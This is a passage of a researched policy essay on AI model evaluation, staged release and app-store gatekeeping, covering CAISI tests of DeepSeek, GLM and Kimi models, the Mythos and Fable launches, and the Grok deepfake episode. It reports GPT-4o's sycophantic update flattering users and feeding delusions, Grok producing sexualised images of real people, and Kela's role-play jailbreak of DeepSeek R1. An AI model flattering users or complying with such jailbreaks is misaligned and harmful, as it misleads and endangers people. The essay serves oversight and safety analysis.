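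The GLM-5.2 assessment took longer and also covered safeguards and hijacking. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks, which hid malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model, and these exposed weaknesses in GLM-5.2 that the public attacks had missed. GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

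The testers also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. They graded how willingly and in how much detail the models answered, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer would therefore count against a model as much as a dangerous one.

A rushed tester can easily underrate a model. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. UK AISI thinks its own results slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up to them. Attackers may put more effort into tuning. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public accounts of hacks of several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026. The attacker reportedly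 ran a DeepSeek model inside a Chinese tool built for testing network security. A standard benchmark might not show what that combination can do. The House report also says that NIST identified Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, and that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

The language testers use can matter as much as the test they choose. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Testers who saved time by asking only in English would have concluded that the model was fairly uncensored.

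The September 2025 DeepSeek evaluation was the broadest. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and covered security, censorship and cost as well as ability. That breadth doesn't explain most of the eight-month lag. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a person who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. If this is right, the US government could already test new models quickly in January 2025, but the public didn't benefit from it.

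### The first private tests of DeepSeek

Private companies published much sooner. Kela, which tracks cybercrime, reported on 27 January 2025 that it had got past R1's safeguards in many ways. One was an old trick that asks the model to answer as an "evil" character. OpenAI had already blocked this trick in its recent models. Kela said R1 gave it instructions for ransomware, explosives and toxins, and argued that R1's visible reasoning made the safeguards easier to defeat because an attacker could see how the model handled a request.

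Two days later NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that DeepSeek's chatbot had failed 83% of its tests by repeating a false claim or giving no useful answer, which put it tenth out of 11 chatbots. The test used only ten false claims, and refusals to answer counted as failures, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the chatbot repeated false claims. On the same day, the security company Wiz said it had found a DeepSeek database that was open to anyone on the internet and included users' chat histories. Meyer (2025), in *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, reports that DeepSeek fixed the problem after Wiz warned the company.

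On 6 February the mobile security firm NowSecure published a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app. The app sent information about users' devices without encryption, so anyone with access to the network could read or change it. When the app did encrypt data, it used an outdated method and stored the key in the app itself. NowSecure had not finished examining the Android version, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

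Wiz and NowSecure found problems in DeepSeek's product that CAISI's tests of the models would have missed. Neither problem affected people who ran R1 on a private server. But users of the app needed to know about the unencrypted data much more urgently than they needed to know R1's score on a maths benchmark.

Security firms and volunteers can take an app apart, watch what it sends, and try known jailbreaks on a public model, but they can't see what happens to the data once it has been sent. NowSecure found that the DeepSeek app communicated with a cloud service owned by ByteDance, but couldn't tell whether ByteDance did anything with the data beyond hosting it. Kela could show that R1 would write instructions for a toxin, but finding out whether they worked would have required specialists and probably a laboratory. Private testers also can't usually get American models with the outer safeguards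 switched off, which makes it hard to compare models' abilities fairly. Some tests need a government's involvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

### Disputes over CAISI's methods

Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private benchmarks or check them for mistakes. CAISI has good reason to keep them private, because developers could otherwise train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. But it could describe the benchmarks better. In May 2026 it promised a detailed account of PortBench, but two months later the GLM-5.2 report still described the benchmark in only two sentences.

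Besides PortBench, the finding that V4 Pro was eight months behind also rests on its poor results on a public set of hacking challenges and on a partly private reasoning test from another organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. A more serious concern is how CAISI combines the results. It gives each of five fields equal weight, so one reasoning test counts as much as three maths benchmarks together. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the maths, so those benchmarks do little to separate the models.

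The reasoning test is missing from the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to a model released six months earlier, compared with eight months for V4 Pro, but some of this apparent improvement may come from the change in tests. Fixing the list of tests in advance prevents testers from picking favourable results within one evaluation, but it doesn't make evaluations with different lists comparable.

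CAISI's cost comparisons depend heavily on which American model it chooses. For V4 Pro, it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability, and found that a task cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus, about 45 times as much.

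Both comparisons can be right. CAISI's is more useful to a company looking for a cheap general-purpose model, and UK AISI's to someone who wants to know how much an attack would cost. CAISI's rule excluded the expensive American models against which DeepSeek would have looked best, but CAISI published the rule, and DeepSeek still came out ahead on cost. In September 2025, CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion, also by comparing DeepSeek with a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average.

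In NIST's announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek results, Lutnick framed the work politically, calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But UK AISI's results give some reassurance that CAISI's measurements are sound. On its own short hacking tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, as CAISI had. On UK AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5, so CAISI's overall estimate was, if anything, more generous to GLM-5.2.

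### Who decides what gets published

Political pressure could affect which results are published, even if every measurement is sound. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, then deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request. Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the White House thought it would conflict with a coming executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put that order into effect.

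CAISI nevertheless published assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. The pause may have applied mainly to American models, but the government hasn't said so. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The July reports had no results on censorship, unlike the earlier ones on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. In his letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the block on reports and say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

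Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, has also objected, asking the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. Under the executive order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Classified tests may be better in some ways, because the government can use secret knowledge about attacks, but a hospital deciding whether to use a new model can't read them, even if the NSA finishes them quickly.

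The centre's ties to the White House may predate the planned transfer of three officials. About six months before October, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre, according to the account relayed by Reuters. The three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, though none of this reporting shows that anyone changed a test result. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", commissioned a report on risks, and would ensure American leadership.

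CAISI is also small. In August 2026 it had roughly 30 staff, about a third as many as UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress and has borrowed another $10 million to spend over two years. Published figures for its annual budget vary between $10 million and $15 million because some leave out the loan. The Associated Press puts the $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's total including the loan. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

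According to an article in Just Security, $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations of Chinese models along with the centre's other work. A House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, and a larger draft bill would authorise $100 million. More money would let the centre keep more people on call and test biology and safeguards as well as hacking in the first weeks after a release. But it wouldn't have made the centre publish its R1 results any sooner if it really had them within a week.

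## Releasing a model in stages

A fast evaluation reduces exposure by shortening the lag. A developer can also reduce exposure by letting fewer people use the model until the evaluation is finished. In the earlier example of a product with a billion daily users, giving the new model to only 1% of them for the week would have cut exposure from 7 billion user-days to 70 million.

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a limited group, and then somebody reviews what happened and decides whether to expand access or stop. Many launches limit access at first but skip the review. With a waiting list, for instance, a company lets people in as it gets more computing capacity, whatever happened with the earlier users. A paid tier limits the group by price, and the company may open the model to everyone just because it has become cheaper to run. A beta label is only a warning and may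 not limit access at all, as with the "preview" of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone could use.

Companies sometimes describe a capacity limit as a release in stages. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned a release in three steps, none of which depended on whether the model turned out to be safe. Anthropic would include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it, then include it again when the company had enough capacity.

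### Who gets the model first

Developers of dangerous models often release them first to trusted partners. A developer knows who these users are and can hold them to a contract, so it can give them abilities that it would block for the public. The June 2026 US order assumes such a stage. But partners such as a bank's security team are a poor sample of the public, so this stage is unlikely to show how criminals or lonely teenagers would use the model.

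A randomly chosen percentage of users is a much better sample. Apple lets developers release iPhone app updates this way over seven days. The update goes automatically to 1% of users on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. The developer can pause the rollout for up to 30 days in total, though anyone can still install the update manually.

Apple's system covers only the app's own code, so it doesn't apply when a company changes the model on its own servers. To introduce a new model gradually, the company has to set up those servers to give it to some users before others.

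A company can also release a model in one or a few countries first. Google opened its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the European Union until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. A country includes all kinds of users, but they may mostly speak one language. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, repeated far more Chinese government talking points in Chinese than in English, so launching it in an English-speaking country would have been a bad way to discover its censorship.

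The last form is to offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. The first group of users doesn't have to be small, but the developer can still withdraw the model or add filters while it is only hosted. The decision to publish the weights is more important than the decision to move to the next stage in the other forms, because the developer can't reverse it.

### What an uneventful first stage proves

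Suppose that n people use a model and none of them has a serious incident. If each person independently has a probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a million users have had no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 300 cases among 100 million users. The table applies the rule to a product with 100 million users that follows Apple's percentages.

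| Share with the new model | Users | Upper limit on the rate, per million | Cases this allows among 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 3 | 300 |
| 5% | 5 million | 0.6 | 60 |
| 10% | 10 million | 0.3 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 million | 0.06 | 6 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. Whether 300 cases would be acceptable depends on how serious they are. A company might reasonably accept 300 upset stomachs but not 300 attacks on hospitals.

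The rule assumes that the first users resemble the later ones and that incidents are independent. The second assumption is false for many attacks. A model may go a month without anyone getting past its safeguards, and then one person posts a working jailbreak online and thousands of people copy it. The month without incidents is very weak evidence of the rate after that.

Someone also has to notice every incident. If only one in ten is noticed, a million users with no reported incident could mean a rate of 30 in a million, or 3,000 cases among 100 million. Harms that are hard to trace to a model are especially likely to be missed. A company hit by malware, for example, usually can't tell which model helped to write it. Slow harms can also be missed, because emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop and each of Apple's stages lasts a day.

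A first stage is much better at catching common problems than rare ones. A flaw that harms one user in 100,000 would harm about ten people in a first stage of a million users, compared with 1,000 in a full release to 100 million. If each person harmed has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the company would get one report on average from the first stage, but would have a 37% chance of getting none.

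### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding more users to a test doesn't fix it if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most of ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests of the update generally looked good. OpenAI then tried it on a small group in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy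 test in its launch process. It decided to launch the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

The numbers were misleading because people often enjoy flattery. One likely cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so testing with a hundred times as many users would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the flattery.

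OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users, AI experts and former technology executives soon raised concerns, according to VentureBeat (2025), and some reported that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

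OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but many people had used it by then. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so at least 71 million people used it on an average day. If most of them got the update, its exposure from Saturday to Monday was around 200 million user-days or more. If OpenAI had kept the update to 1% of users over the weekend, exposure would have been about a hundredth of that. There would also have been fewer complaints, and people who saw a strange answer might not have found anyone else with the same problem. But 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users was still 5 million people, probably enough for OpenAI to notice the problem if it was looking for complaints as well as ratings.

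OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B test looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, who could give OpenAI direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one because it expected few people to notice.

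The first change is probably the most valuable. OpenAI already had a limited group test the model before it decided whether to launch, and some testers sensed a problem, but their doubts weren't enough to stop the launch. An alpha phase could also help, though people who volunteer to test chatbots may be better at spotting flaws than typical users, or fonder of new models.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

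OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages much more slowly, in 2019. GPT-2 could write plausible English, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In February it published the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, several outside research groups studied the unreleased models.

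OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own version of the largest model. OpenAI's caution had delayed access by only about six months, and the model turned out to be fairly harmless.

Anthropic had stronger reasons for caution with Claude Mythos Preview. The model found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to a group of large companies and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release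 similar models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model on 7 April, the first day of the restricted release, and kept using it, though reportedly not for hacking, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems. A developer that restricts a model to trusted partners also depends on its suppliers' security.

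The early access helped defenders. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. It said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws. A longer limited stage therefore helps only if people use the time to fix them.

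In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards robust enough. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic wanted safeguards that were precise as well as strong, and Fable's were deliberately crude. They sent most biology requests, and any hacking requests they detected, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Partners could use Mythos 5, the same model with its hacking safeguards lifted. But Anthropic hadn't published a test that the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met the company's standard or the company had lowered it.

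Outsiders tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of attempts in a public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing period. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without success is consistent with one success every 333 hours or so, if every hour is equally productive. Attackers around the world could easily put in that many hours on the first day.

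The launch also reached far more users. Mythos Preview had gone to roughly 200 organisations. Three days after Fable's release, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic could have released it to 1% of its customers first. The partners' months with Mythos Preview had taught Anthropic a lot about the model's abilities, but much less about how well Fable's filters would work in public use.

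Anthropic wrote that statement because the US government had just ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone. It believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, but said the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. It then relaxed the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide around the end of June.

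Fable's withdrawal shows that a company can recall a hosted model very quickly, even after a general release. It also shows the problem with having no agreed rule for when to recall one. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the danger, so other developers couldn't learn from it what would get their own models recalled.

Anthropic has since made the limited release permanent. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security and biology organisations, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards. More organisations can apply for access to Mythos, but there is no later stage in which the public gets the model without those safeguards.

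### Eleven or twelve days before the weights

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model as a service in July 2026. The gap was similar for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that the model was released on 23 October, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the weights to 4 November, 12 days later.

Those intervals contain seven and eight business days, less than half of the 20 that evaluators want. They still gave outsiders a chance to find problems before the release became irreversible, and the British and American governments used the first interval to test K3's hacking ability. But K3's hosting limited those tests. A developer could make the interval much more useful by giving evaluators the weights privately on the first day.

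Moonshot had also promised K3's weights by a fixed date. It could have withheld them after the government report, but an announced deadline makes that harder because customers and hosting companies plan around it. An interval like this is a staged release only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights, and otherwise it is early access to a service.

### Anthropic's pause in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused general release of its new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

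The six-week delay in CyberScoop's headline was to the start of pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for Anthropic's next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay gives the company more time to improve its security and alignment methods, but it doesn't limit who can use a finished model. The pause on general release is closer to a staged rollout. It has no fixed end date and will end when the classifiers are good enough. That is a sensible condition, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has met it.

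Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. This wait is an experiment and doesn't cover other internal uses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws requiring a longer wait of this kind, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

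Critics think two weeks is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to build self-improving AI to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic has barely slowed down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive. His group's model predicts that a 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland considers the first two estimates highly uncertain and the third slightly too low.

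The 14-day wait could also help evaluators. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, so they could test a model during that time, before it is used to help build the next one. But the wait includes only ten business days, and the pledge doesn't make the research use depend on what the evaluators find.

### Whether staging is worth the delay

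A developer that delays a release may lose customers to its competitors. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Once a rival has released such a model without those safeguards, holding back a similar one prevents little misuse.

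This argument is weaker against a limited release of the first model with a dangerous ability. Defenders can use even a few months' head start to repair flaws before attackers get a similar model, as Anthropic's partners did.

Rivals might also copy the delay. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", and says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He has an interest in this story and gives no figures. Investors may also be less hostile to delay than companies fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

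Limited access also gives the chosen partners an advantage. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase could check their software with Mythos Preview two months before the second group of organisations, and smaller competitors had to wait even longer. Some of the benefit spread beyond the partners, because everyone who uses OpenBSD gets its repairs, but repairs to a bank's private software aren't shared in this way. Anthropic, a private company, chose the first 200 or so partners, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individual security workers that it thinks will probably need the best available hacking tools for defence. Tech Brew pointed out that a group on the chat service Discord had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

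The developer could reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria, letting smaller organisations apply and starting with software that many people share. Some unfairness would remain, because a staged release has to give some people access before others.

A more basic problem is that a stage may only delay the release. If nobody outside the company tests the model, and the company hasn't decided what would make it stop, the first group mostly provides publicity and a list of bugs. The company will also be under pressure to go ahead, because it has usually announced the product and promised it to customers by then.

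A company can avoid this by writing the rule before the first stage begins. For example, it could commit to keeping a new chatbot at 1% of its users for 20 business days and giving an outside evaluator the same version. It would stop if the evaluator found a universal jailbreak, or if more than ten users in a million reported serious harm. The evaluator would publish its results before the company moved to the next stage. The numbers would vary by product, and waiting for reports of harm would be reckless for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The company could still break the rule, but outsiders would know if it did.

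## App stores as gatekeepers

Staged release depends on the developer being willing to hold a product back. Apple and Google, whose stores supply most phone apps outside China, can also block an app. Both companies review apps before listing them and can remove them without going to court. If they refused to list an AI app until outsiders had tested its model, developers worldwide would have a strong reason to cooperate. Neither store's published rules require such testing. The companies also learn little about the model from their reviews, because it usually runs on the developer's servers.

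### What the reviews check

Apple's reviewers check that an app works, scan it for malware and compare it with rules on content, payments and privacy. In its *App Review Guidelines*, Apple tells developers to keep their servers running during review, so a reviewer can try a chatbot with the model it uses at the time. But Apple has said that it reviews most submissions within 24 hours, which leaves time for little more than a few prompts.

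Rule 4.7 of Apple's February 2026 guidelines covers chatbots, mini games and other software that isn't part of the app's own code. Apple tells developers, "You are responsible for all such software offered in your app." They must filter objectionable material, let people report it and be able to block abusive users. Apple doesn't specify how well the filter has to work, so one that fails against a common jailbreak could still satisfy the wording.

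Google makes developers responsible for ensuring that their AI apps don't generate prohibited content, such as sexual deepfakes, voice recordings that help with scams, and "malicious code creation". A strict reading of the last example could rule out many chatbots, since neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused when government testers asked them to work on exploits. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy also requires apps to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google exempts productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts, and these include some of the products through which new models spread fastest.

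Since November 2025, Apple has also required developers to get "explicit permission" before sharing personal data with other companies, "including with third-party AI". According to QAwerk's *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, Google added a matching rule in July 2026. These rules target apps that send data to another company's model. DeepSeek's app can send a conversation to DeepSeek without involving a third party, in which case only the general privacy rules apply.

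Age ratings depend on what developers declare. According to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple has asked developers since 16 November 2026 whether their app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, and apps whose developers answer yes are rated at least 18+.

Reviewers can also miss problems in an app's own code. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Apple listed DeepSeek's app even though the app had switched off the iPhone's protection against sending unencrypted data.

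### Changes after approval

A developer can replace the model on its servers without submitting anything to an app store. Apple bans apps from downloading code that changes their features, but a new model on a server involves no download. Developers must also describe new features and product changes to reviewers, but an unchanged app requires no new submission in which to describe them. DeepSeek's app was in Apple's store ten days before the company released R1, so Apple's original approval did not include an assessment of R1.

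Some developers exploit this gap. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which were disguised as language tutors or workout coaches. After a download, the app sent the user's location, language and an identifier to a server, which determined whether the user saw the harmless version or one that made explicit images from uploaded photos. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms, which a reviewer presumably wouldn't do, seemed to be one trigger for the explicit version. The network had been publishing apps for about a year. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

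Apple had tightened its rules a couple of weeks earlier. Apps must now "proactively prevent and remove" sexual images of people made without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A new rule, 2.5.19, restates the ban on misrepresenting an app during review and then changing it after approval. Apple says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues in the previous year and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse.

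Tsai, who develops Mac software, points out that the old rules already banned these apps, and argues that reviewers can only punish this kind of deception after the fact. The figure of 150,000 rejected apps doesn't show whether he is right, because it doesn't include the apps that got through.

An ordinary model upgrade is harder to police because it usually involves no deception. Rule 2.5.19 gives the example of features or functions that weren't in the version Apple reviewed. It is unclear whether that includes a much more capable model behind the same chat window, but if it does, chatbot companies routinely break the rule.

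### DeepSeek in South Korea and Germany

Governments have used app stores to restrict DeepSeek over privacy, not over what its models could do. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the advice of the country's privacy regulator. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

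On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek didn't comply. It has no office in the EU, so on 27 June the commissioner, Meike Kamp, sent Apple and Google notices under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets people report illegal content to the platform that hosts it.

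A platform that receives an Article 16 notice has to review it promptly and tell the sender what it has decided, but it may decide to do nothing. Google said at the time that it was reviewing the notice. Neither company seems to have announced a block since then.

Regulators normally punish breaches of EU data protection law with fines, and blocking an app would be new, according to heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this approach could turn Apple and Google into "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be treated as illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. The worry is fair, especially because the notice asked the stores to judge how well Chinese law protects Germans' data. But Kamp had few better options against a company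 with no European office. Italy's privacy regulator had tried ordering DeepSeek directly.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own app and is also part of X, Musk's social network. Around the start of 2026, users of X found that they could reply to a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. The OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026) puts the number of images in the millions, based on work by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The New York Times also estimated millions within days, according to a headline cited in Senator Ossoff's office's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026).

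On 9 January three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until X dealt with the problem. They said that the stores' own policies already banned such images, and that the companies had told courts their stores were safer than letting people download apps directly (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). They added that the companies had been much quicker to remove apps for reporting immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

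By then X had limited image generation for non-paying users, but paying users still had the tools, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). X and xAI later restricted edits to photos of real people. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls the rollout of these changes confusing and says users could easily bypass some of them.

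Neither store removed either app. Apple had acted in private, which the public learned only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to the senators. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that both apps violated its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update to Grok as inadequate. It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After more changes, it approved Grok.

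Apple's threat probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because several governments acted at the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened an investigation. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Ofcom, the British media regulator, also opened an investigation and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

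Rejecting an update is also a weak sanction. The previous version stays in the store, and the feature that caused the harm was running on the company's servers, where Apple had no control over it. Grok would have lost new users only if Apple had removed the app, which it never did.

In April, NBC News documented dozens of new sexualised Grok images from the previous month, according to 9to5Mac. There were far fewer than in January, but some users could still get Grok to put real women in towels or skin-tight costumes. CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026) noted in October that Grok was still available. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation that month, nine months after opening it.

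Anyone could have found this flaw within minutes, rather than 20 business days, by uploading a photo of a consenting colleague and asking Grok to undress them. App reviewers could do this test themselves, at least on the version of the model in use during the review.

### Ways round a store

Removing an app from a store leaves several other ways to reach the same model:

- People can use the developer's website. Apple itself recommends this to developers who dislike its rules, telling them that "there is always the open Internet".
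- Other companies' apps can send requests to the model through its API. The store may have no idea which model is answering.
- People can install the app from somewhere else. Android has long allowed this, and Apple permits other marketplaces in the EU and Japan.
- Anyone with suitable hardware can download open weights and run them without an app.

Apple still checks apps that iPhone owners get from other marketplaces, though against fewer rules. The February 2026 guidelines apply the privacy rules to these apps, but not the rule that a chatbot must filter objectionable material and let people report it.

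How much these alternatives matter depends on the harm. Suppose an app would have had 30 million daily users, but a store withholds it for four weeks and a third of those people use the website instead. Exposure falls from 840 million user-days to 280 million, which greatly reduces harms that grow with the number of users. But someone planning a cyberattack will use the website, so withholding the app does almost nothing to stop them.

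### Model hubs and cloud providers

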